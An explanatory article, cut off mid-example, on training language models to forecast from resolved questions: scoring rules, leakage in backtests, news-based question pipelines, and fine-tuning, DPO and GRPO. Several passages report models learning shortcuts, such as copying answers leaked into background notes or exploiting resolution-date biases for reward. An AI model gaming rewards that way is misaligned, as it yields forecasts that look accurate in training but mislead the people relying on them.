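# Training language models to forecast from resolved questions without leaking the future

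## What does it mean to train a forecaster on questions already answered?

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on a one-off event by weighing news, past cases and general knowledge. Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to plentiful numerical data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. The company can build a decent model from similar properties and recent market trends. If a news article then reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building has begun to tilt, it is easy to see which way the price will be pushed, but hard to turn the article into an input for the model.

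Large language models can also read the article. Researchers first asked them to forecast without further training. More recently, researchers have trained them to forecast better by asking questions whose answers the trainer knows and the model does not, then rewarding accurate probabilities.

A resolved question is one whose outcome has been decided and recorded. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from April 2023 about whether Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would achieve liftoff before May 1. According to the background note, SpaceX had its launch license and had called off an attempt on April 17 because of a frozen valve. The resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as each outcome, required the rocket to leave the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on April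 30, so a rocket that exploded a minute after clearing the pad would count as a Yes. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes on April 20.

Other questions ask for a name. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. The criteria required the person's full name and set the parliament's official announcement as the source.

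### Why a frozen model allows fast feedback

Human forecasters have to wait for a question to resolve before they can learn from it. The questions that Halawi and colleagues collected took 42 days to resolve on average, and many interesting questions take years. A language model offers a way around the wait. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends, so it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Developers usually report a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data. Events after the cutoff are still in the future for the model, even though they have already happened.

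A trainer can take a model whose knowledge stops in mid-2025, ask it in 2026 about an election held in October 2025, and immediately score its answer against the actual result. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring forecasts more likely. This method, outcome-based training, needs no worked examples of good reasoning, which helps because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, detailed and correct reasoning about world events is hard to find.

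The trainer also has to choose a forecast date and give the model only material from before that date. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air, whose weights became public on July 28, 2025. Its training questions had forecast dates from August 2025 through February 2026, and its test covered March through May 2026. The original weights could not contain the answers, because the weights came out before the events happened. *ALPHABET* also asked about the same event on several forecast dates, with more news available each time, which produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events.

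### Backtests and live tests

Resolved questions can also be used to measure a forecaster. In a backtest, the forecaster answers past questions using only what people knew at an earlier date. In a live test, it answers questions that nobody can yet answer, and its forecasts are scored as the questions resolve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the live test as the gold standard, but a live test can last months or years, so a laboratory that wants to compare two versions of a model this week will run a backtest. Even ForecastBench, a fast live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is slow by the standards of the field. It lists a new system on its main leaderboard only 50 days after submission, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

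Backtests are fast, but they risk leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. The model may have read about the event in training, despite its stated knowledge cutoff. A search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date may return a page that somebody updated later. The question's wording, or its mere presence in the test set, can also give away the answer.

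The last route, logical leakage, is the least obvious. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved to No. A forecaster that has the test date can therefore answer No without any information about the queen's health.

None of this can happen in a live test, because the answer does not exist yet on the forecast date. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives little credit to backtested claims that models match top human forecasters. Many of the papers behind such claims report leaks in their own pipelines. Fixed question sets also become outdated. Alur and colleagues give the example of a 2023 benchmark that asks who will win the 2024 US presidential election, a question that tests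 memory in a model trained in 2025.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need a score that works on probabilities. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting from the US Weather Bureau. For a yes/no question the Brier score is

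(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. A score of 0 means perfect foresight, 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Suppose now that an event has a true chance of 0.7, and compare two forecasters. The first says 0.7. Seven times in ten the score is 0.09 and three times in ten it is 0.49, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The second rounds up to 1.0 and scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, for an expected 0.30. Rounding up wins on most occasions and still loses on average. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected Brier score is

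p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term depends only on the event. The second is the penalty for forecasting something other than p, and it is zero only when f = p.

A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome comes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some sensible-looking scores are not even proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, forecasters who honestly say 17% average 0.72, while those who say 5% average 0.80. A model trained on such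 a score would learn to exaggerate its confidence, which is why the rewards used in training start from proper scores.

The log score is the other common choice. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it is 0 if the forecaster gave that outcome 100% and negative otherwise, and higher is better. On the die question, the honest forecaster averages −0.45 and the one who says 5% averages −0.54. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not, whereas the same mistaken move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

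### Calibration, skill and base rates

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the events they gave roughly that probability occur. Calibration is only one part of good forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show why. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 cardinals will become pope. The first knows nothing about the Church and gives every cardinal 1%. One of the 100 is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second follows Vatican politics and gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins, so 20% of the 10% forecasts come true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. The informed forecaster looks worse by calibration, though anyone with something at stake would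 prefer that forecast. The Brier score ranks the two correctly here, but by a small margin, with an average of 0.0099 for the ignorant forecast and about 0.0085 for the informed one.

Those two numbers are tiny, but the ignorant forecaster's 0.0099 took no skill, even though it is far below the 0.25 of a coin toss. When events of some kind happen with frequency b, a forecaster who always says b expects a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for even-odds questions and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. A score of 0.20 on close elections can therefore show more skill than 0.05 on rare events, so Brier scores from question sets with different base rates are not comparable.

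Averaging scores across the two kinds of question doesn't help much. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the rest has an average Brier score of about 0.125. A second forecaster has no skill on the rare events but lowers the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better. Which forecaster is better depends on what one needs forecast, and for floods and wars it may well be the first.

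### Versions of the same score

Researchers also use the name "Brier score" for different formulas. When a question has several possible outcomes, many add up the squared errors over all of them. This scale runs from 0 to 2, because a forecaster who is certain of the wrong answer errs by 1 on that answer and by 1 on the right one. On the main test set of Ye and colleagues, spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes scored 0.771, and their trained model scored 0.626, which would be a very poor score on the yes/no version.

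*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a different scoring rule for Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets. The rule treats each possible answer as its own yes/no question, averages the binary scores within each event, and then averages across events, so that an event with dozens of answers does not outweigh the others. The final score is between 0 and 1.

Chandak and colleagues also call their score the Brier score, but they flip the sign so that higher is better. Their model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so a model with no confidence in its answer (q = 0) scores 0 either way.

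The Metaculus baseline score is the log score rescaled so that 50% on a yes/no question earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus also averages each score over the time the question was open, so early forecasts count for more than late ones. Its peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

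ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes about 71%. This is different from the percentage of answers that were right. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an index of 51%. The index's inventors first called it strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, it rewards moving the forecast to 0% or 100%, as the naive die score does. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already close to reporting one's true probabilities, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds.

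| Score | Perfect forecast | Always saying 50% on yes/no questions | Worst | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, binary | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | lower |
| Brier, summed over outcomes | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | lower |
| Brier, flipped | 1 | 0.75 if right, −0.25 if wrong | −1 | higher |
| Metaculus baseline | 100 | 0 | −897 (forecasts stop at 0.1%) | higher |
| Brier Index | 100% | 50% | 0% | higher |

### Human yardsticks

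A forecasting score means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so studies compare models with people who answered the same questions. The hardest human benchmark is superforecasters, people with a proven record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a contest that began in 2011 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore recruited a few thousand volunteers, including a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, and picked out the best 60. Their forecasts were on average almost 30% more accurate than those of career intelligence analysts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015)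 found that the superforecasters kept their advantage two years in a row, whereas an advantage due to luck would have faded.

Superforecasters are hard to use as a benchmark for AI because they are few and their time is expensive. ForecastBench collected their forecasts once, in 2024, and compares newer models with them on different questions by statistically adjusting for difficulty. On that basis, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but it warned that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams, where they perform best. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters'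 work.

Crowd forecasts are cheaper. Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. It beats most individual users because their errors partly cancel, so a model that does worse than the crowd may still do better than its typical member. On the 914 test questions of Halawi and colleagues, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.149, where lower is better, and the best language model without search at the time scored 0.208.

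Market prices also serve as forecasts. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, a token pays one dollar if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 8 cents suggests a chance of about 8%. Having money at stake seems to produce decent forecasts. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined over 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market, and found that events happened roughly as often as the prices implied. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026) reports that Kalshi predicts Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions about as well as professional forecasters do.

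The fit between prices and outcomes is worst for the cheapest contracts. Buyers of Kalshi contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, so those prices overstated the chances of unlikely events. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. On Polymarket, the estimated bias depends on how returns are averaged. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when they pooled all the money, lost 6.3 cents when they weighted every contract equally, and gained 4.1 cents when they first grouped related contracts by event.

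A market price can also differ from the traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders put all their wealth on their preferred side. In that model, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 70 cents could reflect an average belief from 49% to 91%. Under other assumptions about how people bet, the price and the average belief are the same. Prices also get more accurate as a market nears its close, so a fair comparison uses the price on the date of the language model's forecast, not the last price before the question was resolved.

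## Where do the questions come from, and how can they give away the answer?

### Why forecasting platforms run short

Outcome-based training needs many questions because a single outcome carries little information about a forecast. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average. On any one question, however, the first scores better by 0.07 if the event happens, and the second scores better by 0.13 if it doesn't. The average gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

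Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket have resolved questions with written criteria, so researchers started there. Halawi and colleagues gathered 50,343 questions from five platforms for their 2024 study. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found that only 21,149 of those questions had resolved. Halawi and colleagues' quality filter left 5,516, all of them yes/no questions. Dai and colleagues read 50 of the raw questions and judged only 28% well defined. Some of the others had no deadline (whether Jamaica would beat Mexico) or concerned the user's private life (whether the user's chess rating would pass 1300).

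A common way to filter out junk questions is to require a minimum number of forecasters. On Manifold, a platform where people bet play money, more than half of the questions resolved in each month from July 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, according to Paleka and colleagues. They found that this rule also removes many reasonable questions that attracted no bets, especially those that resolve quickly. The supply shrinks further with each new model, because a question is usable only if it resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them sooner after release.

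Another problem is that most of the questions are yes/no, so a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Suppose one attempt in five reasons well and gets the right answer while the other four guess. On a yes/no question, two of the four guesses will be right on average, so two thirds of the successful attempts are guesses. If the question asks for a name and a guess succeeds one time in twenty, guesses make up only a sixth of the successful attempts.

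Platform questions also cover a narrow range of topics. Chandak and colleagues point out that all the big platforms have too many questions about US politics, and that each has its own specialty: cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, technology on Metaculus, and sports on Kalshi. ForecastBench adds questions that software writes by filling in templates from databases, which creates a different imbalance. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts. Nearly all of those asked whether some type of violent event would become more frequent in a given country over 30 days.

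Questions from forecasting platforms are still useful for training. Chandak and colleagues trained the same small model on either 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold or 20,000 open-ended questions made from *Forbes* articles. They had to go back five years to find enough Manifold questions. On open-ended test questions, the flipped Brier score (higher is better) rose from −0.009 to 0.004 with the Manifold questions and to 0.086 with the *Forbes* ones. But the open-ended training did not help on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 Metaculus questions to their final training set.

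### Turning news articles into questions

News outlets report the outcomes of many events every day, and a language model can turn each report into a question that someone could have asked beforehand. Chandak and colleagues built their training set, OpenForesight, this way from 248,321 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. *Forbes* supplied 44% of the articles and the *Hindustan Times* 32%, and the rest came from the *Irish Times*, Deutsche Welle and CNN. The mix partly reflects which outlets allow archiving, since Reuters and the Associated Press no longer let the archive used for OpenForesight collect their pages.

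A language model, DeepSeek-V3, read each article and wrote three draft questions about it, each with a background note, resolution criteria and an answer. The instructions required the answer to appear word for word in the article, be at most three words long and not be a number. The question had to be in the future tense, with an opening date at least a few days before the article came out. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, then did most of the filtering.

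| Step | Questions left | Share of drafts | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 744,963 | 100% | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | 40% | Questions that the article does not clearly settle, that look backward or that have several right answers |
| Choice of the best | 157,260 | 21% | All but one question per article |
| Leak repair | 150,500 | 20% | Questions that still contain their answer after rewriting |
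| Answer type | 62,279 | 8% | Questions with numeric answers |
| Date | 52,183 | 7% | Questions that resolved before January 1, 2024 |

The most common fault in the draft questions was that the article did not unambiguously support the stated answer. About four articles in ten yielded no valid question. When several questions from one article were valid, the second model picked the one whose answer would matter to the most people. Chandak and colleagues wanted to train Qwen3. They applied the final date filter because its developers never published a knowledge cutoff and the model mostly treated events of 2024 as still to come.

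The leak repair deleted only a few thousand questions but changed many more. Over 40% of the questions that reached this step contained the answer, although the instructions had forbidden it. The mistake is easy to make when the writer can see the answer. For instance, a line describing the accepted format may use the right name as its example. The second model replaced such details in the background note and the criteria with generic ones, which fixed about 90% of the cases. A simple text search then removed every question that still contained the answer.

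The finished set cost about $2,200 to make. Names of people account for nearly 45% of the answers and places for another 20%. As a check, Chandak and colleagues gave a larger Qwen3 model each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly. That is good evidence that the recorded answers match the articles, but the check didn't test whether anyone could sensibly have asked the question, or forecast the answer, before the article appeared.

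### What filtering is worth

To check whether the filters matter, Chandak and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with identical settings and tested each version on questions made from articles in *The Guardian*. Training on 30,000 unfiltered draft questions made the model worse at forecasting than it had been before training. Training on 30,000 questions that had gone through only the leak repair improved it. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter led to higher accuracy and a better Brier score than training on the 30,000 repaired questions, in a third of the training steps.

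Chandak and colleagues suggest shortcut learning as the probable cause of the first result, though they did not test this separately. If the background notes of many training questions contain the answer, a model earns more reward by looking for a name to copy than by weighing evidence. That habit doesn't help on test questions that contain no such name. The 2026 conference version of their work, *Curating the Future*, gives the result more prominence and states in its lay summary that unfiltered questions make models worse by teaching shortcuts.

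I would put less weight on the size of the gap between the two successful runs.

The test set had only 207 questions, and the 10,000 fully filtered questions all came from *Forbes*, so the source of the articles changed along with the filtering. The harm from unfiltered drafts is better supported, because a mechanism explains it and 40% of the questions contained the answer.

### Answers older than the article

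Articles often appear after their news is already known. For example, a July newspaper article may mention an appointment made in March. If the trainer treats July as the resolution date and gives the model articles up to June, the model can find the answer in them. For the training set, Chandak and colleagues used the earlier of the article's date and a date proposed by the question-writing model. They did nothing more to correct the dates because of the expense.

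They were stricter with their test set. They began with 1,000 questions written by a stronger model, and had another model with web search try to answer each one and find the earliest date on which the answer was public. They dropped the questions it could not answer and those whose answers had become public too early. They then reviewed the rest by hand and kept 302. Among other things, they rejected questions based on an article that only announced a plan, such as the venue of a conference still months away, since the venue could change.

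Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) took the search for early answers further in *FutureSim*, a test in which AI agents move through the first three months of 2026 day by day and forecast as the news arrives. One draft question asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The organization had already named Mexico in a notice on January 16. GPT-5.5, searching the web, concluded that the answer was clear even earlier, on November 11, 2025, because Canada had just lost its measles-free status and the United States and Mexico were the only other countries close to the limit of 12 months of local transmission. Goel and colleagues discarded the question.

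Filtering also removed questions that models could answer confidently from material up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, since the recorded answer might be mistaken. More than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles yielded 330 questions, about 3%. On 229 of the 330, none of the four best models ranked the right answer first in its final forecast. The web-access filter removes questions with wrong recorded answers, but it also removes questions whose true outcomes are difficult to find online, so the set leans toward well-publicized events.

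### Reading the answer off the calendar

A question can give away its answer even if its wording is flawless and its dates are correct. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a time traveler from 2035 who asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and promises to grade your answer. If nobody had found any by 2035, the traveler could not yet know the outcome. Since the traveler can grade you, the answer must be yes.

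The question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday works the same way, except that its answer has to be No. A question that asks whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve to Yes at any time before then, but it can resolve to No only when the deadline passes. If the question asks whether something will last until a deadline, only No can come early. A dataset of every question resolved so far therefore includes these early outcomes but omits the questions still waiting for their deadlines.

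Suppose a platform lists 100 questions about whether various wars will break out before 2036, and four of the wars begin within six months. A researcher who downloads the resolved questions at that point gets only those four, all with the answer Yes, because the other 96 are still open. In a test, a forecaster that works out the grading date can exploit this deliberately. In training, a model can learn the bias without working out the date. It receives a reward each time it gives a high probability to a war with a distant deadline, so it learns to overestimate the probability of such wars.

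Paleka and colleagues looked for questions of this kind in published benchmarks. Halawi and colleagues had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 without checking whether each one could have resolved either way in that period. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues that is unrelated to Prophet Arena, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

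Both figures are lower bounds, and neither is large enough to explain a good score by itself. Paleka and colleagues concede that trivial questions may not change how models rank if every model benefits equally. These questions matter more when models are compared with a human crowd, because the people made their forecasts while the questions were open and had no grading date to reason from.

### Questions written with hindsight

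Questions made from news can also give away the answer, because their writer already knows what happened and news covers events more than non-events. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A model that can identify questions made from articles can lean toward Yes without any information about schools.

Questions can also give away the answer by being too specific. One question in Daily Oracle, the news-based benchmark of Dai and colleagues, asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero, but the answer is Yes. Another question gives the exact number of cases in an apple juice recall before the recall had grown to that size. Paleka and colleagues estimate that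 over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the judgment subjective.

Some questions never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. A program that builds questions from late-2025 news will hardly ever produce that one, so a model trained on its questions gets too few examples of collapses. Investment researchers call this survivorship bias, since a study of the funds that exist today leaves out those that failed.

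Dai and colleagues took precautions. For each article, their pipeline wrote one question with the answer Yes, one with the answer No, and two multiple-choice questions. A model invented three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. A language model then gave each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, including whether the question revealed new information and whether earlier articles could have answered it. The pipeline kept only questions that scored at least 13 of the 14 points. This left 16,783 yes/no and 14,727 multiple-choice questions covering 2020 through 2024.

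People found it very hard to judge whether earlier articles could have answered a question. Four people scored a sample of 60 questions, and Dai and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement averaged 0.26 over the seven criteria but was only 0.02 on this one, barely better than chance. The language model matched the four people's consensus on this criterion 83% of the time, but that is weak evidence that it judged well, because they agreed so little with each other.

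### How much can a weak classifier get right?

To measure the shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021 that could not forecast. They trained it on the earlier questions in a dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news articles. They balanced the yes/no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. On Daily Oracle, DeBERTa scored over 80% on the yes/no questions and up to 80% on the questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%.

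The classifier can legitimately do a little better than chance, since it can learn from past questions that some kinds of event are rare. For a rough idea of how much better, the same method scored 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, which people wrote before the event. Most of its success on Daily Oracle must therefore come from the way the questions were made. Perhaps the Yes questions contain details from real reports, while the No questions read differently because the writing model had to invent them. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with a newer model and better instructions, the classifier's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

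These findings matter less for the benchmark's original purpose. Dai and colleagues built it to measure how a model's accuracy changes as events move further from its training data, and they found that accuracy on yes/no questions fell by about 22% on average between 2020 and 2024. A shortcut that is equally easy to use in every month raises accuracy throughout but doesn't remove the decline. Dai and colleagues also showed that platform questions, whose topics and quality shift from year to year, produce no clear trend. The same dataset would be a poor choice for training, because reinforcement learning would soon teach the model to use a pattern that a 2021 classifier can find.

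### Repairs and their limits

To remove logical leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This means selecting questions by their deadline and ignoring the date they resolved. The Sudan question would be dropped because its deadline is in 2036, while a question with a deadline in December 2023 would stay whichever way it turned out. The remaining set is smaller and contains only questions with short deadlines, and skill at forecasting next month may not carry over to forecasting the next five years.

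The bias toward events that happened is harder to remove. One partial fix is to change each news-based question slightly to create a similar one that resolves the other way. This balances the answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that the altered questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

Deleting the answer's exact words also has limits, as one of Chandak and colleagues' examples shows. The question asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records about its exchange visitor program by July 23, 2025. The answer, Marco Rubio, is not named in the question, but the background note mentions that the US Secretary of State, Rubio's position at the time, sometimes issues such directives to universities. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, whom the retrieved articles described as making similar demands. After training,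 it answered Rubio and cited the background note in its explanation. Chandak and colleagues present this as a case where training corrected a wrong answer, but it is at least as much a case of the model reading the background note more closely.

The question's title also leaks information, because it presupposes that somebody will set Harvard a one-week deadline. The leak repair could not have fixed this, because the model was instructed to leave titles unchanged.

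### Writing the questions first

Hindsight cannot influence questions written before the events happen. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasting tools, describe a system that writes such questions automatically. Between September 27 and October 2, 2025, the system wrote questions with deadlines from mid-October to the end of December, and it resolved them in January 2026. Every deadline had passed by then, so every question could resolve either Yes or No, and its deadline didn't reveal the answer.

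The system starts from short texts that suggest a topic. Most are recent news articles, and 500 are revenue forecasts for large American companies. An AI agent reads each text, searches the web and proposes one to seven rough questions. Another agent adds precise resolution criteria. The search was essential because without it, models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when the operator had already moved it to 2026.

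Separate agents then grade each question for quality, clarity and whether another agent will be able to resolve it. The system keeps only questions with the top grade on all three. It produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 starting texts and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates. Three agents independently looked up each question's outcome, and a fourth, running on a different model, decided the 131 cases where they disagreed.

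After an expert forecaster checked 100 of the results by hand, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the questions were flawed enough to need canceling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Because the sample was small, the true share of flawed questions could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so it may be no lower than on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who read another sample accepted about 75% of the questions, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise faulty.

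Of the questions, 29% resolved Yes, close to the rate on Metaculus, without anyone balancing them. Stronger forecasters also did better on them. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 (lower is better) and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155, while always predicting 29% would have scored about 0.21.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced that it intended to do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved No. A model trained on such questions would learn to expect delay. Unlike the patterns in Daily Oracle, this is a fact about institutions and will still hold for questions that nobody can answer yet.

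Resolving agents are weakest on questions about obscure events. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. But it is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents got that question wrong because they relied on search results and the answer was in a database.

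The method also requires waiting for questions to resolve, which training on already resolved questions was supposed to avoid. Three months of waiting produced 1,499 questions, about 3% as many as OpenForesight has. Once the questions have resolved, though, researchers can use them to train any model whose weights were fixed before October 2025.

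## How does a model learn from outcomes, and how much does it gain?

A resolved question supplies an outcome but no example of the reasoning that should lead to it, so the model has to produce the reasoning itself. The trainer then uses the outcome to decide which attempts to encourage. Researchers first trained models to imitate their own best attempts, then trained them on pairs of better and worse attempts, and later used reinforcement learning, which also accounts for how good or bad each attempt was.

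### Imitating the forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples so that it produces similar text. For each training question and forecast date, they collected 16 forecasts by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 different news articles and instructions. They kept a forecast and its reasoning only if the forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's on that date.

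Selecting forecasts that beat the crowd on a single outcome favors bold ones. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 60% chance. A forecast of 75% beats the crowd whenever the event happens, six times in ten, while a forecast of 45% beats it only four times in ten. The selected forecasts therefore tend to be exaggerated even if no forecaster knows more than the crowd. To limit this, Halawi and colleagues dropped every forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before using them as examples. Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the newest 6,000, as many as their budget allowed.

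The full system, which combined forecasts from the original and fine-tuned models, had a Brier score of 0.179 on the 914 test questions (lower is better). Using only the original model raised the score to 0.186, and also removing the news articles raised it to 0.206. Fine-tuning improved the score about a third as much as the news articles did. The method requires a crowd forecast for every training question, which rules out most questions made from news articles.

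### Choosing the better of two forecasts

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained a model without using crowd forecasts. They took 9,800 Polymarket questions that had resolved between July and mid-December 2024 and had the model forecast each one repeatedly until it gave two different probabilities. They ranked the probability closer to the outcome as better, so if the event had not happened, 4% ranked above 8%. They then used Direct Preference Optimization to adjust the model's weights, making the better attempt in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

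Training improved the forecasts of two models with 14 billion weights each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on a test of 2,300 later questions. Phi-4's score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.212 to 0.197, where lower is better. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196.

The training prompts also contained news summaries, so the models might have improved just by reading recent news. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained a control version of each model on the same pairs but picked the "better" forecast at random. The Phi-4 control scored 0.214, and the DeepSeek-R1 control stayed at 0.212. So about two thirds of Phi-4's gain and all of DeepSeek-R1's came from the outcomes. Few later studies include such a direct control.

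A ranking ignores the size of the difference between forecasts, however, so choosing 4% over 8% counts as much as choosing 4% over 90%. It also favors exaggeration. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 95% ranks above an accurate forecast of 70% seven times in ten. The results are consistent with this. After training, DeepSeek-R1 came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome on 33% of the questions, up from 23%, but it also missed by more than 70 points on 8.5%, up from 7.5%.

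### One GRPO update, step by step

Reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward. Most of the forecasting studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. GRPO compares several rollouts on the same question, each a complete attempt by the model, from its reasoning to its stated probability.

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of March, and the trainer knows that it did. The model answers four times from the same articles. Because its output is partly random, these four attempts, called rollouts, give a cut probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The update then has three steps.

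1. **Score.** The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. The four rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64.
2. **Subtract the group mean.** The mean is −0.225. The differences, called advantages, are +0.215, +0.135, +0.065 and −0.415.
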